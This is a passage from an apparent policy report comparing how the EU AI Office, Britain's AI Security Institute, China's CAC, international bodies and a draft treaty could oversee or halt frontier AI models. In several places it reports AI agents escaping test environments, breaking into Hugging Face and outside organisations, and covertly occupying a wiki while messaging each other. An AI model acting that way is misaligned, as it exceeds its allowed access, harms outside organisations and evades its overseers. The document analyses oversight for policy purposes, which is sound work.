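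If the evaluation finds a serious systemic risk, the Office can use Article 93 to require the lab to add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Office can first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the lab may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a lab up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to complete the other steps first. It can fine a lab for breaching its duties, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure.

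These are serious sums even for the largest labs. At Anthropic's August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, the maximum would be:

0.03 × $65 billion = $1.95 billion

That is about 11 days of revenue, compared with 24 minutes for the largest single fine under any of the US state laws. The maximum fine would actually be lower at first, because the Act bases it on turnover from the previous financial year and Anthropic has grown very quickly.

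A lab also has better legal protection than Anthropic had in June. The Commission must send the lab its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing any fine, and the lab can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. This process is slower, however. The Commerce Department got Fable withdrawn in one evening, while the AI Office would normally spend weeks on an information request alone.

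If a model were withdrawn from the EU, the lab could also keep training it and selling it elsewhere. The threat of withdrawal still matters to labs because they would lose valuable European customers, but withdrawal would only partly protect the world from the model.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler was well placed to know, since his firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on Wednesday 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

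One set of questions concerned safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Office wanted to know how labs prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators receive, what labs do with their recommendations and how labs monitor a model after its release. Only some leading developers received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others.

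The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions. Copyright matters to authors and publishers, but a summary of training data does little to prevent a catastrophe. Far more companies appear to have received questions about copyright than about security, understandably, because Article 53 applies to many more models than Article 55.

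The documents were titled "Simple request for information". If a company does not reply to one, the Commission can issue a second request and then fine the company for failing to answer, according to Euractiv. A lab can therefore delay for some time before it risks a fine.

Virkkunen first identified recipients in October, when she named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Neither the EU nor any US state has shown that it can get answers from a Chinese lab. Nobody has reported whether the Chinese firms replied to the EU, but the EU can at least threaten their access to a large market.

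In October the Commission turned to the Hugging Face break-in and a separate case in which Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 9 October Virkkunen told the Act's scientific advisers that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

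It is not entirely clear whether these were the August requests or new ones, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* suggests they were new. It reported that the Commission contacted both companies in October about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both labs in December, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. The proceedings would be the first real test of whether the AI Act covers a model that a lab never released.

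### Models that were never on the market

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. This exemption may cover the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service.

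A Commission official read the Act differently, telling Euronews that the AI Office would not enforce it during testing, but that it would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The text of the exemption gives the Commission some support, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) pointed out, and OpenAI's agents did attack a real company. But that exclusion seems to have been written for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had intended to keep its test isolated. Bloomberg's sources mentioned another argument, that the incidents revealed a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is hard to reconcile with the exemption unless the Commission can connect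 the failure to a model that was already for sale.

That connection may exist, because several models took part in the break-in. If one of them was available to European customers at the time, OpenAI already had Article 55 duties for it. The AI Office could then ask whether OpenAI had assessed the danger of running that model with reduced safeguards, and it would have a much stronger case than if it relied only on the research model.

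Even if the Commission's reading prevails, the AI Office will be able to act only after a model escapes. It could punish a lab for damage a research model did in Europe, but it could not order the lab to stop running the model beforehand. The fear of a large fine might make labs more careful, though they are already embarrassed by such incidents and have not managed to prevent them. Legislators are discussing whether to amend the Act, but an amendment would take much longer than any of the current investigations.

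### How the Office learns about an incident

Brando Benifei, who guided the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from "a company blog post", then called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Commission officials gave a different account at the end of July, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were describing their own contacts, so they are probably right about the sequence. Benifei's underlying complaint still holds, because in either version the Commission found out when a company decided to tell it.

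In another incident, OpenAI's agents occupied an abandoned German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

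The code of practice has firmer deadlines, including five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But the agents on the wiki stole nothing and did no damage that anyone has measured. There is no clear deadline for reporting a model that behaves in a way its developer never intended but causes no obvious harm. A regulator would want to hear about such cases as warnings, before a similar model causes harm.

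Anyone can also submit a complaint to the AI Office, people who work with a provider can report violations in confidence, and a business that builds on a model can complain that the provider has broken the rules. The whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable for dangerous research models, because customers never see those models. If OpenAI's staff had not noticed the wiki, none of these channels would have revealed it any sooner.

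### Thirty-eight people for AI safety

A Commission official told Soares that in July the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. Its AI safety team had 38 people, and its regulation and compliance team had 34. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 in the evaluation unit, which is probably the safety team counted on a slightly different date.

There are roughly ten frontier labs in the world, so 38 people would be about four per lab. Anthropic alone has six evaluators from METR working inside the company. The AI Office's staff also have to read incident reports, run evaluations and follow the science, so very few of them can concentrate on any one lab.

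The Commission has asked for 38 more employees, but whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that, given the shortage, the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This is sensible, and it makes the large batch of copyright requests look like a questionable use of scarce lawyers.

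A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict. The panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate it. In October, panel members told Virkkunen that leading labs were building more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. But the panel members advise part-time and cannot replace permanent staff who know a particular lab's systems.

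National authorities are further behind. Each member state had to name a single point of contact for market surveillance by 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission by March 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU cited this delay as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027. The delay affects frontier models less, because the AI Office supervises their providers directly.

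### The pressure from Washington

The AI Office does not depend on labs for money, but it belongs to a Commission that also negotiates with the United States over trade. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most frontier labs that the Commission can regulate are American, so a fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar response.

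Nobody has shown that Trump's threats have delayed an AI case, and a few months between the first questions and formal proceedings would be quick for the Commission. But the political leaders who would approve a fine against OpenAI would also have to deal with any American tariffs that followed. A separate agency with its own board would be easier to protect from that conflict.

The Fable order and California's lawsuit against OpenAI also make it harder for Washington to complain that Europe has singled out American companies. A European case based on published evidence would look fairly restrained by comparison.

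### Britain's testers

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the science and technology ministry. It checks models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, looks for ways around their safeguards, and funds outside research, including the Alignment Project.

The institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is well over twice the size of the AI Office's safety team, although many of the staff do research and not all test new models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) put the government institute's funding at £400 million to the end of the decade, roughly the same amount per year. The government had given existing regulators only £10 million to prepare for AI.

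AISI has no legal right to test models. Each lab decides which models to provide, how early and with how much access. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading labs had not yet given the institute access to models before release, although they had agreed to this at the Bletchley Park summit five months earlier. Access has improved greatly since then, and AISI took part in the long effort to break Fable's safeguards before its launch.

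The best public example of its influence is from 2025, when OpenAI let the institute test the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. The testers had non-public access, including to versions of the models without their usual refusals. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said it responded by changing the product, retraining some of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, and adjusting how it enforced its policies.

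AISI's findings therefore changed the safeguards on products that millions of people use. Both products still went on sale, and no lab is publicly known to have cancelled or postponed a release because of the institute's findings. OpenAI also wanted to find these weaknesses. If a lab disagrees with AISI about whether a problem is serious, the institute can only try to persuade the lab or warn ministers.

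The Tony Blair Institute argued that AISI should have a secure legal basis but should not become a regulator. Labs share sensitive information with AISI because they trust it as an independent technical body, and they might share less if it could punish them. This concern is reasonable, because a lab that faces a fine has a motive to let its lawyers answer every question.

But trust works only while the labs want to cooperate. A separate British regulator could use AISI's evidence without involving the testers in enforcement. To avoid a gap like the one between CAISI and the US export-control bureau, the regulator would need a duty to obtain and consider the testers' results before acting.

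In 2024 the UK government was preparing a bill to make the labs' voluntary safety commitments binding and give AISI more independence. The government had not introduced the bill by September 2026.

### China's filing system

In China, a company needs government clearance before it offers most chatbots to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the system under measures that took effect in August 2023. They cover generative AI services in mainland China that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot.

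The company first assesses itself against a technical standard from February 2024, which requires it to check samples of its training data and compile at least 2,000 test questions about 31 kinds of risk. It then puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A newer national standard, in force since November 2025, keeps this general approach.

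The company sends the CAC's provincial office its assessment, test questions, list of blocked keywords and information about its training data. Officials there review the documents and question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had tested models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba, and that the process could take months. If the provincial office is satisfied, the central CAC makes the final decision, and an approved service receives a filing number.

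The Chinese term for this procedure is "filing", but it works much like a licence. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it. The CAC can also inspect a service later, require the company to explain its data and algorithms, and suspend the service if it breaks the rules. No Western regulator routinely runs a comparable check on every chatbot before its release.

The check barely covers catastrophic risk. The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups, which include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The "core socialist values" group covers terrorism and violence, so some questions may deal with weapons. But the standard does not require a company to find out whether its model can carry out a cyberattack, deceive its developers or escape from a test.

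A pass mark of 90% is also the wrong kind of test for a catastrophe. Suppose a model refuses to help with a biological weapon 99.9% of the time. It would easily pass the refusal test, but a determined user who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have a good chance of success:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A regulator can tolerate a few rude or politically embarrassing answers because each does limited damage, but even one correct set of instructions for making a pathogen may do too much damage to accept.

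Chinese officials know about these dangers. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and updated a year later, discusses loss of control and the misuse of biological and chemical knowledge. But the framework is guidance and does not add tests to the filing procedure.

The filing rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese lab could therefore run a dangerous model internally without filing, just as an American lab can run one outside the AI Act's normal reach. Several Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, and the CAC cannot recall downloaded copies even if it suspends the company's chatbot.

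### What each combination allows

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to models | Can demand it | By agreement with the lab | A condition of public release |
| Strongest power | Withdrawal from the EU market; fines of up to 3% of turnover | None over labs | Refusing or suspending a public service |
| Technical staff | 38 in the AI safety team | More than 100 | Not published |
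| Tests for catastrophic risk | Required of labs with the most capable models | Its main work | Very limited |

The AI Office has broad powers but modest expertise, so it is well suited to dealing with labs that hide information or refuse access. It can see that a company has not filed a risk assessment without deep technical knowledge, and it can fine the company for refusing. A dispute over what a model can do would be much harder for the Office, because the lab would have more people, more computing power and a better understanding of its own system.

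AISI, by contrast, can find a weakness that the lab's own staff missed and help fix it within days, without a hearing or an appeal. This is probably the quickest way to make a cooperative lab's model safer, but it doesn't work with labs that refuse to cooperate.

The CAC can already block a model's release, a power that safety advocates in other countries want for their regulators, but it needs better tests and people who can run them. China could add tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control by changing a technical standard, which is far easier than creating a licensing system. It is much less certain that the CAC would hold back a leading Chinese model on those grounds while its makers were trying to catch up with American labs.

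The EU could also improve its position fairly cheaply, because Article 92 lets the Commission appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. A group such as METR could examine a model under the AI Office's authority, and the lab would risk a fine if it refused to cooperate. However, the few such organisations already work for the labs, so the Office would have to check their independence and compete for their time.

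## International bodies that exist now

A regulator can block a model in its own market, but it usually cannot stop a foreign lab from training one. Governments have set up several international bodies that deal with AI, but none can order a lab to halt a model. Only the Council of Europe's convention creates legal duties, and those fall on governments.

These bodies can still help governments agree on the facts, test models in the same way and warn each other about accidents.

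| Body | Members | Who runs it | What it can require |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The experts, with support from the UN Secretariat | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | Any state that ratifies it, if it helped negotiate the text or receives an invitation | A conference of the member governments | Laws or other measures to protect human rights, and regular reports |
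| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Britain coordinates | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that choose to join | Based in Shanghai | No known power over labs |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | The US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier | Nothing that either side has published |

### Agreeing on the facts at the UN

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research on the benefits and risks of AI and summarize it in an annual report. The first report was due at the Dialogue's opening meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies and researchers discuss the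 findings at the Dialogue, which will meet again in 2027, in New York.

The panel's mandate requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The experts can conclude, for example, that models have learned to escape test environments, but they are not supposed to tell governments to stop labs from training such models.

These bodies' conclusions could still help with a stop rule. Governments will not agree on a danger threshold while they disagree about whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Officials in Washington and Beijing may also find it easier to accept a finding from a panel with American and Chinese members than one from the other government.

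But the panel has no right to see a lab's test results. It depends mostly on published research and reports once a year, so it would be slow to pick up an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. Its mandate also excludes military AI. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The US government has more frontier labs under its control than any other, and it may ignore the panel's reports.

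### A treaty whose members check themselves

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU, Israel and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations.

A state that signs the convention is not bound by it until it also ratifies. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last of these ratifications arrived on 10 January, the convention would take effect on 1 May. No signatory ratified it in its first year.

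A state that ratifies the convention must make sure that public bodies using AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It can apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or choose "other appropriate measures" for them. It must also consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights. This is the convention's closest provision to the stop rule, but it does not require a ban, and any ban would cover particular uses, not training.

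The convention's exemptions cover much of what matters for frontier models. A state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer might argue that a test in which AI agents break into an outside company meets this condition, but the condition was probably meant for tests on members of the public.

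Each government also sets up its own body to oversee compliance. The government must report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states that have ratified the treaty, within two years of joining and regularly after that. The other governments can discuss the report and make recommendations, but they cannot send inspectors or impose a fine, so a government that does little and presents it well faces few consequences.

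The Council's AI committee has produced HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights. The committee adopted it in November 2024, and any government or company can use it without waiting for the convention. It is better suited to assessing a system that decides who receives welfare payments than a model that might escape its developers' control.

### Running the same tests in several countries

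The network of national AI institutes deals more directly with dangerous models. Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is not based on a treaty, and its members mostly pay for their own work.

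Its most useful work is joint testing. In one exercise, members tested two models with publicly available weights in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. They found that the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. They also compared AI graders with human reviewers and found that the AI graders' reliability varied too.

A stop rule that applied in several countries would need those countries to agree on how to test models. If testers in London and Tokyo get different results from the same model, a lab can dispute any threshold that depends on the test. Agreeing on methods takes time, so it is much better to do it before anyone has to decide whether to halt a particular model.

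However, the network cannot give its members access they do not have at home. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI test unreleased models only when labs agree. China is not a member, so even a perfectly standardised test would leave out about half of the world's frontier labs.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China launched it in Shanghai a year later. China wants it to help countries share AI technology, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and technical standards.

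The organisation is only a few months old, so China's plans are a better guide to it than its record. The Chinese government published an action plan for global AI governance on the same day as Li's proposal. Among many other things, it calls for systems to test models for risks, share information about threats and respond to emergencies. The Shanghai organisation could do some of this for countries that have no testing institute and don't belong to the Western network.

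The Shanghai organisation could also spread China's existing tests, which barely cover catastrophic risk. Two sets of standards would make it harder to agree on one danger threshold. The US government is very unlikely to accept rules from an organisation that China founded, so the organisation will probably have little influence over American labs.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have almost all the frontier labs, so a deal between them would matter more than one among dozens of other countries. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, during trade talks in New York, the two countries held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

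On 24 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman referred reporters to other officials when they asked whether China had agreed to an emergency hotline with the United States (TMTPost, *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？*). By 26 September, both governments had confirmed a channel for communicating about incidents, along with a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and another exchange in or by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

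Before the summit, Trump played down the prospect of new rules. He wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent announced the main result on CNBC the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not any limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's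 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations but is vague about what a human has to do. It could mean that a commander approves each strike, or that a commander approves a whole campaign once and leaves the rest to software. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found no explanation from either government of how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement also does not limit the training or release of models.

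It is less clear whether officials held the more detailed exchange promised for November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, but neither government appears to have published an account of it. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. They have not announced any common test or standard.

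### What would follow a warning

The United States and China plan an AI incident channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely reason to use it. This could happen if a group of agents escaped during testing at an American lab and broke into a Chinese hospital's computer network. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects both governments to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both analysts spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

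The lab would first have to notice the incident, and OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The lab would then have to tell the US government, but no federal law designed for frontier models requires it to do so. California would normally give the lab 15 days to report to the state, which would not have to pass the report on to Washington. Triolo told VOA that both countries need domestic reporting systems before the channel can work properly.

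Chinese rules, by contrast, require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The Chinese government could therefore know about the attack on the hospital well before the US government knew that an American lab had caused it.

US officials would next have to decide whether to send a warning. Neither government has said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials might hesitate because a useful warning could reveal what an American model can do and help people who want to sue the lab.

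The message would also have to reach someone who understands it. Bessent and He run economic policy, and neither has technical staff who analyse escaped agents. Triolo expects both sides to need dedicated specialists. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident that affected nuclear command systems should go quickly to the two leaders.

Chinese officials would then have to judge whether to believe the message. Christopher LaRoche thinks it is unclear how either side could assure the other that an intrusion was not deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

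A rough calculation shows how much a warning might help. Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is an 80% chance that the intrusion is a deliberate attack. They believe that Washington would report a real accident 90% of the time, but would also use an accident as a cover story in 30% of deliberate attacks. After receiving a warning, they should put the chance of an attack at:

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 57%

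This is an improvement, but not a very reassuring one. If the warning included detailed logs that are hard to fake, so that only 5% of deliberate attacks would come with such a warning, the probability that the attack was deliberate would fall to about 18%. Silence would raise it from 80% to about 97%, because officials would expect to hear about an accident. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a channel can make things worse if a lab's poor monitoring leaves its own government unaware of an accident.

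If Chinese officials believed the warning, they could disconnect the hospital's network and look for the same agents elsewhere. They could ask Washington to halt the model, but nothing either government has published would require Washington to comply. The Commerce Department could not easily force a halt either. Its order against Claude Fable 5 restricted foreigners' access to the model, and an order like that would not obviously stop an American lab from running a model internally.

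A Chinese warning about a Chinese model would raise similar problems. If the lab had published the weights, China would also be unable to recall the copies, even if it told the United States exactly what the model does.

The channel may not cover a dangerous model that has caused no incident. If a lab's tests showed that a model could disable a power grid, the stop rule would apply at once, but both governments describe the channel as being for incidents. A warning at this stage would be the most valuable, because the other country could strengthen its defences in time. However, a rival would also learn from the warning that such a model is possible, and might be tempted to build one.

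Some Chinese commentators want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed questions for the November talks in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article carried by Wallstreetcn. They include how to define a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report. Answers to these questions would make the channel more than a means of contact and bring it closer to an agreement.

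### A first step or a substitute?

Modest agreements have sometimes led to binding ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer provided for research and information sharing but set no limits on chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a treaty requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

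People who see the AI bodies as first steps hope for something similar. A binding rule needs a shared definition of danger, tests that both sides trust and officials who know whom to call. The existing bodies can work on all of these now. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks much closer to a stop rule.

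Others worry that the talks will take the place of a binding agreement. A government that attends a summit and opens a hotline can claim to be acting on AI safety without restricting any of its labs. When there are several bodies, each government can also favour the one that requires least of it. Climate policy is a discouraging precedent. The UN's climate science panel dates from 1988 and the framework convention from 1992, but by 2023 global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% above their 1990 level.

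Current politics support the pessimists' forecast. McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, and Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

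But if a treaty is that unlikely, the existing bodies are probably not displacing one. The talks require few resources, and a working incident channel would be worth having even if it led to nothing more. The risk of talks displacing a treaty will become more serious if another large accident creates real demand for binding rules and governments respond by scheduling more talks.

Trump and Xi will probably meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A published list of reportable incidents, with a deadline for reporting them, would be good evidence that the dialogue is making progress. It would not require either country to stop a model, so it should be among the easier things to agree on.

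## A treaty body with inspectors: the draft superintelligence agreement

A list of reportable incidents would not require the United States or China to stop their labs. A treaty that could stop a lab needs limits that every member accepts, inspectors who can check them and a way to deal with a member that cheats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty, with fifteen articles and commentary on most of them.

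The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with today's methods would kill everyone. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafters think even a 10% chance of that outcome justifies a halt. The halt could last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving safety problems. The drafters accept that no government is ready to sign.

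### Limits on training

No inspector could safely test whether a model can destroy humanity, so the draft limits the number of computing operations that developers use in training:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
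| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The draft would ban training runs starting at 10²⁴ operations. The FRONTIER Act and the three state laws apply at 10²⁶, a threshold a hundred times higher, and only add duties. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for its R1 model, so the draft would forbid anyone to repeat that training run. The drafters would have preferred to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

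In the middle band, a developer would have to show its training code and data to the treaty's technical body, which could order a pause if the model developed worrying abilities. People could keep using existing models.

That last permission now looks too generous. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the work existing models do was not obviously bringing superintelligence much closer. Eleven months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A treaty signed today would probably also have to control how labs use their most capable models, which the drafters admit is much harder to verify than training.

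### Counting the chips

Training needs specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. The draft measures them in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Anyone with more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Owners of small clusters could move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

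The number 16 comes from the training limits. If each chip does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole group does:

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

It would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small company could therefore do modest training without telling anyone, but a banned run would be impractical.

Each government would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Tracking them is fairly practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

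The 120-day deadline is much less realistic. In the drafters' own timetable, authorities monitor clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of more than 100 chips by day 100, but they are still looking for the smallest clusters in the second year. Some honest governments would miss the deadline, and inspectors would struggle to tell them from dishonest ones.

The drafters also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors overlooked 1% of a million chips, those 10,000 chips could complete a banned training run in a little over a day.

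### Limits on research

Chip limits weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years. An unregistered group of 16 chips could then do in nine days what takes it two years now.

The draft therefore restricts research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of training one model across scattered computers. Governments would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest. Researchers could still develop AI for medicine, self-driving cars and other specific uses.

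Each country would need an agency that knows who the researchers in its territory are and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and auditors could work inside the riskiest organisations. This oversight is conceivable because, by the drafters' estimate, leading AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers. As precedents, the drafters cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear weapons information secret by default, and a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

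This is still the weakest part of the draft. Inspectors could detect a data centre by its heavy electricity use, but the drafters concede that a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers would leave almost no trace. The ban would also be very unpopular with researchers, whose cooperation the inspectors would need.

### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could admit others. The Council would set policy and the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint the director-general of the Coalition Technical Body, which would do the daily work. The Council would make all its decisions by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

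Two governments that distrust each other could easily block everything, so the director-general has an emergency power. Suppose the technical body discovers a method that cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of ten. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general could lower the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations the same day. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. The director-general could also change the cluster size that requires monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research.

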